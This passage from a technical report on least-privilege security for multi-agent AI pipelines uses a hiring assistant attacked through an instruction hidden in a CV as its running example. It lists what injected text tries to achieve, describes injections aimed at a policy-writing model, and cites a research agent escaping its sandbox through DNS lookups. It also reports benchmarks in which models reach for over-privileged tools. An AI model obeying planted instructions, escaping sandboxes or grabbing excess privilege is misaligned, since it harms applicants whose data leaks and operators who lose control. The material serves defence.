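{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "recruiter-17",
  "aud": "slack-gateway",
  "scope": "slack.send:julie",
  "exp": "09:10",
  "act": {
    "sub": "notification-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The "aud" field, short for audience, names the only service that should accept the token. If the hidden line in the CV causes the notification agent to try to send an email, the mail server will reject this token because its audience and scope are wrong. An attacker who steals the document agent's token for the retrieval system can search CVs until 9:05.

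RFC 8693 does not require each new token to be narrower than the last, so the company has to enforce that through the authorisation server's policy. It also requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the latest actor. Earlier actors are included for information, so an investigator can use them afterwards, but the Slack gateway cannot refuse a request because of an agent further up the chain. Every hop also needs a call to the authorisation server, which makes six calls in this example.

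NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions than a scope name. When the recruiter later asks the assistant to email the shortlisted candidates, the company could use the extension to list the permitted recipients, though the list would still include the false applicant.

Some tasks, such as indexing new CVs overnight, have no user behind them, so the agent needs its own authority. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, a consultancy's guide to one such system, Stevens (2026) chooses whose authority to use for each tool server. One query runs with the employee's authority, the agent uses its own identity for the data warehouse, and ordinary backend software sends email after someone approves it. The same split would suit the hiring assistant.

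### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Capability tokens let an agent restrict a permission without asking a central server. They descend from Hardy's capabilities but use cryptography instead of the operating system. Researchers at Google introduced one kind, the macaroon, in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key.

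Say the Slack gateway holds a secret key K and issues the orchestrator a token for sending Slack messages. The orchestrator adds two restrictions before passing it on:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "send Slack messages")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient is Julie")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 9:15")

The notification agent receives the three texts and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add another restriction by computing s₃ from s₂. It cannot remove "recipient is Julie" because that would require s₀, which it cannot derive. Adding "recipient is anyone" has no effect because the gateway recomputes the whole chain from K and requires every restriction to hold.

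Any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret K, so it could also create new macaroons. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token and includes a fresh public key in it. The matching private key travels with the token, and the next holder uses it to sign a further block of restrictions. Services need only the issuer's public key to check the token.

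| Method | What the log can show | Who can narrow the authority | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The recruiter | Nobody | Every agent has all the recruiter's rights |
| Token exchange | The recruiter and the chain of agents | The authorisation server | A call to a central server at every hop |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | The permission and its restrictions | Any holder | No automatic record of who added a restriction |

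Token exchange is the better default for a pipeline inside one company because it can record which agent acted, which an investigator will want to know. Capability tokens suit agents that create many short-lived sub-agents or run where they cannot reach the authorisation server. Normally, anyone who holds either kind of token can use it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension, prevents this by making the caller sign each request with a private key, and a macaroon can include a similar condition.

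### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP client in the agent's software calls an MCP server, which offers the tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, dated 28 July 2026, which make authorisation optional. A server that supports authorisation and is reached over the web should follow OAuth 2.1. A server launched on the agent's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, in practice often a static key.

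Where the rules apply, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for anything else. If the server calls another service, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from forwarding the client's token, so it has to obtain a separate one. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding would make the logs confusing and let an attacker who compromised one service use the token at others. Short-lived access tokens are recommended but not required.

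The same guidance covers a consent attack that it calls the confused deputy problem. An MCP server sometimes acts as a proxy, using one fixed ID with an outside service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may remember the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the proxy's authorisation code goes to the attacker. The proxy must therefore ask the user to approve each client separately. This approval step does not prevent an agent from being misled by text in a CV.

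Under the rules for scopes, clients should request only the permissions they need. But if a request fails for lack of permission, the server names the missing scope, and a client acting for a user should ask for a new token that covers the old scopes plus the missing one. Permissions can therefore grow during a task, and a hijacked agent can trigger this by attempting something it isn't allowed to do. The authorisation server can grant or refuse the new token, and may ask the recruiter to approve it first. NIST's post warns that people who get too many such requests click "allow" by reflex.

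The July release closed some gaps by requiring clients to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names one, and by barring them from reusing one server's client credentials with another, according to the Model Context Protocol release notes (2026). Requests also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can apply rules without reading the message body. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may still follow earlier rules, so a buyer should ask which version a server implements.

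An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that employees already log in to. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the provider signs a short-lived statement that a given user may reach a given server through a given client, which the client then exchanges for access. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The extension would spare the recruiter a separate consent screen for every tool.

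MCP's core rules still assume that a person approves access in a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), the protocol's two lead maintainers, acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* that callers are increasingly agents with their own identities, acting for absent users or handing narrower authority to sub-agents. Their remaining work includes a standard way to recognise those identities, rules for delegation and full DPoP support. For now, a company that wants the chain of tokens in the table above has to build it outside the protocol.

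### What the Agent2Agent protocol requires

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents, including agents from different companies that cannot see each other's internal workings. The hiring assistant would need it if an outside firm's agent checked candidates' references. According to the guide *A2A Protocol*, version 1.0 requires encrypted connections in production, and the receiving agent must authenticate every request. Credentials go in the web request's headers, separate from the message itself. The protocol leaves enforcing least privilege to the receiving agent. The security firm Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* cautions companies not to assume that A2A carries a user's permissions along.

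Each A2A agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the authentication it expects. The publisher may sign the card, and clients should verify the signature if there is one. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator must still decide which signers to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key. The choice of signers matters because a signature can include the location of the key that verifies it, as a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation shows. An attacker can sign a false card and point to their own key, and the signature will pass verification.

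### Drafts at the IETF and the NIST project

Several groups are trying to standardise what these protocols leave open. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. The draft mostly combines existing standards, and leaves out of scope how a request in ordinary language becomes a list of permissions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining OAuth extensions so that evidence of the user's consent accompanies delegation over several hops. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the logs, which often record isolated events without showing who delegated what to whom. All of these are drafts that may change or be abandoned.

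In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies and publish a practical guide. The proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the candidate standards. The project would link each agent's actions to its identity and to the user it acts for. It would also track where an agent's input came from, information that the five checks of SP 800-207A lacked, and use it in deciding what the agent may do.

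Booth and colleagues excluded outside agents that come from untrusted sources, so the project would not cover the reference-checking agent. They also excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system adds retrieved passages to a model's input. It is unclear whether that rules out the document agent, which uses retrieval as one step in a larger task. If it does, the project will not cover the route by which the false applicant's instruction entered the pipeline.

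The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". A company building a pipeline now will have to choose its own design before the guide is published.

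### What a signed message proves

Agents, retrieval systems and tools can also sign the messages they exchange. The sender computes a short digest of the message and signs it with its private key. The receiver checks the signature with the public key in the sender's certificate. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Unlike mutual TLS, signatures still work when the message passes through a proxy.

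A signature protects only the parts of a message it covers. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing a web request's path does not protect its method (such as read or delete) or the destination server's name unless the sender signs those too. An attacker can also capture a signed message and send it again. To prevent that, the sender adds an expiry time and a unique number, and the receiver rejects any message whose number it has seen before.

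RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends these measures between model, retriever and tools, and suggests that they minimise exposure to poisoned or malicious tools. They protect against an impostor's tool or a reply that someone changed in transit, but not against a genuine tool that returns a hostile document. If the retrieval system signs the passage from the false applicant's CV, the signature confirms only that the passage, including its hidden instruction, arrived unchanged.

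The retrieval system could at least attach a signed statement of origin to each passage, such as "from a CV uploaded by applicant 212", and no later agent could change that statement without being detected. But the document agent forwards a summary in its own words instead of the passage, and that summary carries only the document agent's signature.

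## Limiting what each agent may do with its tools

Identity and signatures establish who sent a request, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent may take. A tool policy is a list of rules that defines those actions, and a policy decision point checks every tool call against it before the call runs.

### Where a limit can apply

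The simplest limit is on which tools an agent has, and many developers set no other. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to expose, but by default they do not authorise each call based on its arguments, so an agent that has the Slack tool can message anyone.

OAuth scopes have a similar gap. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits an operation, such as making a payment, but doesn't limit its values to those the user's task implies. Even if a service caps payments at $500, an agent told to pay $100 could pay $499.

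*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a check on whether the current step needs the tool, and limits on how much data returns to the model and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Calls and time can also be limited.

| What the limit covers | Example in the hiring assistant |
|---|---|
| Tools | The notification agent has no database tool |
| Arguments | It may message only Julie |
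| Number of calls | It may send one message |
| Task | Its permission covers the summary and nothing else |
| Time | The permission ends at 9:10 |
| Returned data | The SQL agent receives names and qualifications, but no phone numbers |
| Delegation | The orchestrator cannot give a sub-agent more authority than its subtask needs |

### A policy for the notification agent

For the recruiter's first request, a complete policy could look like this:

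```
agent     notification-agent
user      recruiter-17
task      send the applicant summary to Julie
valid     09:00 to 09:10
default   deny

allow slack.send
  when    recipient == "julie"
  and     body.length <= 3000
  and     attachments.length == 0
  and     not (body match "http|www")
  limit   1 call
```

The policy denies by default, so it blocks email and any tool added later without naming them. It forbids web addresses because a link can carry stolen data to an attacker's server when someone opens it.

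When the recruiter later asks the assistant to invite the shortlisted candidates, a new policy replaces the old one:

```
agent     notification-agent
user      recruiter-17
task      invite the shortlisted candidates to interview
valid     10:00 to 10:15
default   deny

allow email.send_invitation
  when    candidate_id in [104, 131, 212]
  limit   1 call per candidate
```

Here the developer has replaced the general email tool with one that accepts only a candidate's number. Ordinary software looks up the address and fills in a fixed text, so the agent cannot add anyone else's details. This stops the email that passed all five checks of SP 800-207A, even though the false applicant, number 212, is on the shortlist. But the recruiter can no longer ask the assistant to write each candidate a personal note.

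| What the hidden text in the CV tries to achieve | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email everyone's details to the false applicant | Blocked | No rule allows an email with free text |
| Send the summary to another Slack user | Blocked | The recipient is not Julie |
| Send Julie a hundred messages | Blocked after the first | Call limit |
| Send a message once the task is over | Blocked | The policy has expired |
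| Add a link to the attacker's website | Usually blocked | The pattern misses an address without "http" or "www" |
| Praise the false applicant in the summary | Allowed | No rule covers what the message means |
| Include candidates' phone numbers in the summary | Allowed | The policy checks the text for web addresses, but not for phone numbers |
| Send Julie nonsense, so that the real summary never arrives | Allowed | The one permitted call is used up |
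| Plant an instruction for an AI assistant that reads Julie's messages | Allowed | The message is free text |
| Get the false applicant an interview | Allowed | The applicant is on the shortlist |

### How Progent enforces such rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks tool calls against rules much like these. Each Progent rule has the form

```
allow | forbid  tool  when { conditions },  fallback action
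```

The conditions test the call's arguments. They can compare values, check whether a list contains a value, measure a list's length or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The language has no terms for the time or the number of calls, so the notification agent's other limits would need separate software.

When an agent calls a tool, Progent takes four steps:

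1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the forbid rules first, and blocks the call if the conditions of any of them hold.
3. It tries the allow rules, and runs the call unchanged if the conditions of any of them hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error that suggests trying something else. It normally returns the error, so that an agent that has encountered an injected command can still finish the user's task.

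A language model writes the policy but takes no part in these checks. It drafts the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, the model first decides, without seeing what the tool returned, whether the policy might need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

That result may contain injected text, so Progent does not rely on the model's proposal. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ counts as a narrowing if

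A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and as an expansion otherwise. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval. To tell them apart it uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If there is none, the update is a narrowing.

Suppose the first policy lets the notification agent message anyone on the recruiting team, and the agent then looks up Julie's Slack name. Restricting the recipient to Julie narrows the policy. Adding the email tool because a CV mentions it expands the policy, and so does replacing Julie with someone else, even though only one recipient would still be allowed. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Injected text could still cause a narrowing that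 removes a permission the task needs, which would stop the work but give the attacker no new permissions. A company can also set fixed rules that apply before the task's policy, and no task policy can allow what they forbid.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of injection attacks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Utility stayed about the same. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. A careful human reviewer reduced it to 0%, and only 6% of updates were expansions that needed a decision.

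Progent also worked on a pipeline with a coordinator and six sub-agents. With one policy for the whole system, it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Shi and colleagues then injected text aimed at the model that updates the policy, such as an instruction to allow all tools if it was working on an update. Attack success rose only slightly, but the developers ran these attacks themselves, which is weaker evidence than independent adaptive tests.

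Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task needs. For this reason, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered a travel agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The false applicant's interview invitation is the same kind of attack.

### Removing unneeded data from permitted calls

A permitted call can also carry more private data than the tool needs. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks, and between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained unnecessary private data. In one example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the cancer centre's name and street address when the city would be enough. Even with explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% of calls contained unnecessary data. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

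Progent can only allow or block such a call. ToolMinimize rewrites the call by deleting a field, making it less specific, replacing it with a placeholder or shortening it. In 307 live calls, this cut a score for privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call was still valid. But the score counts only data the software detects, and on a harder benchmark its standard detector found 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. For the hiring assistant, it would be more reliable not to fetch the phone numbers.

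Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply this idea earlier in the process. Their design creates a new agent for each task and gives it only the user data the task needs. The notification agent would then receive only Julie's name and the finished summary, so it would have no applicant records to leak.

### MiniScope and SkillScope

Writing rules for every argument is a lot of work when a service has hundreds of methods. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid most of it by reusing the OAuth scopes that services already publish. MiniScope ranks one scope below another if the broader one permits all the same methods and more. The agent submits a plan, and a solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

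minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one chosen scope permitting each planned call.

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if not, and the cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. The user then refuses the chosen scopes or allows them once, for the session, or permanently, as with app permissions on a phone. In one example, an agent answering an email finds an instruction in it to delete the message afterwards. Deleting it requires full access to Gmail, so the user sees a surprising request and can refuse.

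MiniScope added 1% to 7% to running time. It does not stop an agent from making a different call within a scope the user has granted, or the same call with different arguments. For example, the notification agent could use its permission to send Slack messages to write to anyone.

The set of scopes that allows the fewest methods is not always the least intrusive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. If the assistant could find an interview time in either the recruiter's calendar or the recruiter's mailbox, neither permission would include the other, and counting the methods each one allows would not show which exposes more.

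*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) looks for excess privilege in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One skill, meant to chart a user's work sessions, also sent its report to a stranger on Telegram and collected the user's command history. The paper defines an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it.

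SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, picks out suspicious ones, and generates user requests that would trigger them. It then replays each request with the suspicious action removed. If the action is excessive, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for tasks that call for it. It found at least one over-privileged action in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or about 10%. After rewriting, 89% fewer of these actions ran, and all the legitimate tasks in the test still worked.

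| | MiniScope | SkillScope |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During the task | Before anyone publishes or installs the skill |
| What it judges | The scopes a plan needs | Each action, including its data and destination |
| Who decides | The user | The software, by replaying tasks |
| Main gap | Misuse within a granted scope | Behaviour that appears only after installation |

The company could use SkillScope to screen a skill before adding it to the hiring assistant. An instruction in a CV arrives after that screening, though, so the company would still need MiniScope or Progent while the assistant runs.

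### Who writes the policy

A developer can write and test a policy before any hostile text arrives. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, favours this approach in its guidance and lists two common mistakes: giving an agent every available tool, and relying on the agent's judgement about when to use one. But the developer does not yet know what the task will be. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, and then to summarise the same issue. Only the first task needs write access, and only to one comment box. A policy written in advance has to allow comments on any issue a user might name. Starting a new session for each task would solve this, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

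The user knows the task but may not read the permission prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but the figure is consistent with NIST's warning about approval by reflex. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use under MiniScope, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user.

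Better approval prompts can reduce the burden on users. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes Conleash, which turns each approval into a reusable rule with limits. For example, approving one message to Julie could also allow later messages to her, but not to anyone else. On 984 test traces, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. In a small study, 15 of 16 people preferred it to ordinary prompts.

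A language model can write a policy for each task in seconds, though not always a good one. In the MiniScope experiments, commercial models chose the smallest set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and also granted sensitive ones it did not. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore reduce the unneeded permissions but make it leave out more of the needed ones.

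The risk is greater when a model rewrites the policy after reading untrusted text. Text in a CV that causes the notification agent to send an email may also cause the policy model to permit it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that avoids this by predicting an upper limit on permissions before the agent reads any files or tool output. Sub-agents derive their permissions from that limit. The drawback is that an agent sometimes has a legitimate need for more permissions partway through a task, which is why Progent allows expansions with approval.

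These approaches work better together. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that selects permissions for the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. In the hiring assistant, the developer could permanently rule out free-text email, a model could narrow the remaining permissions before any agent opens a CV, and the recruiter could decide whether to expand them.

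### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

When a policy allows several tools that could do a job, the agent chooses among them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could complete it. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection.

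Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, but in 35 tasks it chose one after trying two ordinary tools.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not fix its premature use of powerful tools. In one Qwen model, this training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but premature use rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, lowering premature use in Qwen3-8B to 27%.

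An easier approach is to show the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by rerunning the 544 tasks on eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry after errors, or both. The table gives the share of tasks that five of the models completed without any powerful tool.

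| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19% | 22% | 40% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4% | 6% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 52% | 69% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 15% | 30% | 20% |

The labels look better than this by ToolPrivBench's own measure, on which they halved Qwen3.5-397B's premature use of powerful tools, from 38% to 19%. But that measure doesn't count powerful tools used after the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, and with labels alone the model often tried all three ordinary tools and then used a powerful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, scored low because it usually stopped after the errors and reported that it had failed.

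Irrelevant labels giving a response time did not reduce premature use by any model, so the information about privilege mattered. Privilege labels have to come from a trusted source, because a tool's supplier could mark a dangerous tool as harmless. None of these tasks included an attacker, and an injected command could push an agent towards the powerful tool much harder than a lost connection does. If an ordinary tool is enough, it is safer to leave the powerful one out of the policy.

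### Splitting powers between agents

Some combinations of permissions are dangerous even if each permission is reasonable alone. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker's text can get it to find private data and send it out. GitHub's MCP server once provided all three, because it could read issues posted by anyone, open private code, and publish changes. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three, and not to rely on filters.

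Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision. Meta also allows some changes to an agent's abilities within a session, so an agent could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because its context may still contain injected text from the web.

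In the hiring assistant, the document agent has A and B, since CVs are untrusted and private, but it cannot send anything. The notification agent has C and no data store of its own. Each agent passes the rule when its tools are considered alone, but the orchestrator connects them, and together they can send the candidates' details to the false applicant. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by separate agents can combine in this way. A designer should therefore apply the rule to every path through the pipeline. The first policy above does this by restricting C so that Julie is the only recipient.

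Critics object that the rule seems to offer more safety than it does. Meta's diagram, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled every pair of properties "Safe", but an agent with A and C, which reads hostile web pages and can change things, could still post spam or delete public files without touching private data. Evoke Security (2025) objects that requiring human confirmation shifts the burden to the user. Meta itself warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, and says that the rule supplements least privilege but does not replace it. The rule works best as a quick test for designs that need more protection. A tool policy can then limit the damage an agent can do with the two properties it keeps.

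### Agents that click and type

The policies described so far depend on tools with meaningful names and arguments. A browser or computer-use agent acts through clicks and keystrokes on a screen. A rule might allow a click 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top, but the button there could be "Save draft" on one page and "Send" on the next. Shi and colleagues put these agents outside Progent's scope. They suggest that a future policy could confine clicks to one region of the screen, which might keep an agent inside one program but would not distinguish the program's buttons.

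Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more promising approach called ceLLMate, which checks the requests that a browser sends to a website. Posting a comment on GitLab sends a request to GitLab's server no matter how the agent clicks, and a policy can allow or block that request. The website's developers have to describe what its requests mean, and predicting the right policy from a user's task remains an open problem. If the hiring assistant had to send email through a webmail page, the company would need such a description before it could enforce even the rule about recipients. It wouldn't need one if the assistant used a dedicated tool such as send_invitation.

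## Separating agents, credentials, memory and network access

A tool policy governs only the calls that reach its enforcement point. A program that can open its own network connections and read the mail server's password can send email without the send_invitation tool. If an agent has a tool for running code, an attacker can use injected text to make the agent run such a program. None of the hiring assistant's agents has a tool for running code, but the document agent opens thousands of files from strangers, and a flaw in its PDF reader could let one of those files run an attacker's code.

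Microsegmentation should leave an attacker with little to reach, even one who fully controls an agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes such an attacker and proposes controls meant to hold anyway. The design is for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, and the paper reports no measurements. Companies do not always have such controls. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents in both systems it examined could run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, use the file system without restriction and connect to outside addresses.

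### Containers and virtual machines

When several agents run inside one program, they share its memory, files and passwords. The first step is to give each agent its own container, which limits its view of the machine to its own files, processes and network connections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also recommends that each component receive only explicitly granted credentials and controlled environment variables, which are settings where developers often store passwords.

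Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw can let an attacker escape from any of them. Stronger isolation methods put more barriers between the agent and the kernel.

| Method | What stands between the agent and the host's kernel | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions that the kernel itself enforces | Very low |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Slower for programs that make many system calls |
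| Micro-VM, such as Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Some memory, and a few hundred milliseconds to start |

Ordinary containers are probably enough for the SQL and notification agents, which run only the company's own code. The software that opens CVs should run in a micro-VM.

A sandbox helps only if everything the agent does has to go through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that runs its tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment with access to one folder and a list of approved web addresses. But tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server are outside the sandbox. Another agent, NemoClaw, avoids most of this problem by starting the whole agent inside a sandbox.

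How long the sandbox lasts also matters, since a temporary container stopped the OpenClaw infections. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex already work this way, with a separate cloud sandbox, copy of the files and network limits for each task.

The performance overhead of isolation looks manageable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews IsolateGPT, which separates third-party components and lets them interact only through defined interfaces controlled by permissions. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to running time on most of the queries its developers tested. The review also covers DeltaBox, which can return an agent's environment to an earlier state within milliseconds because it saves only what has changed.

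### Outbound network limits

A hijacked agent that can read private data still needs a way to send it out. Podala Narasimha blocks all traffic by default and allows an agent to reach only three destinations: DNS, the gateway in front of the tools, and the model provider. The rules have to use domain names instead of IP addresses because the IP addresses of outside services change. The agent has no direct route to the system that manages the cluster, so it has to make any changes to the cluster through a tool server.

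*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes four known ways for attackers to get around a list of approved names, and an open-source system built to block them. The system runs each job in a Firecracker micro-VM without a network card, and all the job's traffic passes through a proxy on the host machine.

| Weak point | How an attacker uses it | What Tracekit Box does |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups (DNS) | Hides data in a name, so that the lookup carries it to the attacker's server | The VM cannot make lookups; the host makes them |
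| Internal addresses | Points a name at a private machine, or at the cloud service that issues credentials | Refuses these addresses even if the name is on the list |
| Rebinding | Changes a name's address between the check and the connection | Connects to the exact address it checked |
| Domain fronting | Names an approved site on the outside of an encrypted connection and a different one inside | Requires the outer name to match the one the agent requested |

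Ghosh cites OpenAI's report from September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover. Podala Narasimha's rules leave the same route open unless the lookup service also filters requests. Domain fronting may also still partly work, because Tracekit Box does not decrypt most connections and so cannot compare the inner domain name with the outer one.

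If the agent requests a site that isn't on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. That suits a developer who is watching a coding agent install packages. In the hiring assistant, the document agent should never need a new site, so it is better to refuse the connection outright, which also spares the recruiter a prompt.

Tracekit Box is a first version, and the evidence for it comes from its developer. It passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including checks that the VM had no network interface and could not reach the cloud credential service. Feeding random and malformed input to its parsers exposed nine faults, which Ghosh fixed. Tracekit Box still runs Firecracker without the extra confinement that Firecracker's "jailer" program provides.

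### Credentials that the model cannot read

Tracekit Box keeps keys out of the model's reach by giving the agent a placeholder and leaving the real key on the host:

1. The operator gives the key to the proxy and ties it to particular hosts and to one header, a labelled field in a web request.
2. The agent writes the placeholder in that field when it calls the service.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination and substitutes the real key.
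4. If the placeholder or the key appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it. It also removes the key from any reply.

The agent can use the service normally, but an attacker who injects text to get the key can obtain only a placeholder, which works nowhere else. A company can get much the same protection by putting the key in a separate container with the tool that needs it.

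Either method prevents theft, which matters because a stolen key can be used outside the pipeline until someone revokes it. But if the SQL agent's tool holds the database password, a hijacked SQL agent can still misuse the password by sending queries through the tool, which adds it to each one. The company needs the tool policy to guard against this misuse.

### Separate memory for each user and task

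All recruiters share the hiring assistant's long-term memory, so one poisoned sentence can reach them all. Podala Narasimha warns that sandboxes that persist from one user to the next have the same problem, and recommends a new sandbox for each session.

Memory has to outlast a session to be useful, so the company should divide it rather than erase it after each session. Each recruiter would have one area for lasting preferences and a separate area for each hiring task, which the system would delete when the task ends. A sentence from the false applicant's CV could then affect later work on that vacancy, but it would never reach other recruiters.

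Ordinary software should choose the memory area based on the recruiter's login. If the model passes the recruiter's name to a memory tool, injected text can make it pass a different name.

The drawback is that what the assistant learns from one recruiter cannot help the others. For facts that everyone needs, such as the company's interview rules, a person can maintain a shared file that the agents may read but not change.

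### Retrieval under the user's access rights

A retrieval system usually copies documents into an index and searches the copies. The program that builds the index needs access to every document, and if searches run with its permissions, the document agent can retrieve a CV that the recruiter has no right to open. This can happen by accident, because a vague question is enough to bring up a passage from another department.

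Podala Narasimha uses token exchange to name both the user and the agent, and lets the tool server grant only what both may do. Adding the limits of the task gives a rule for retrieval:

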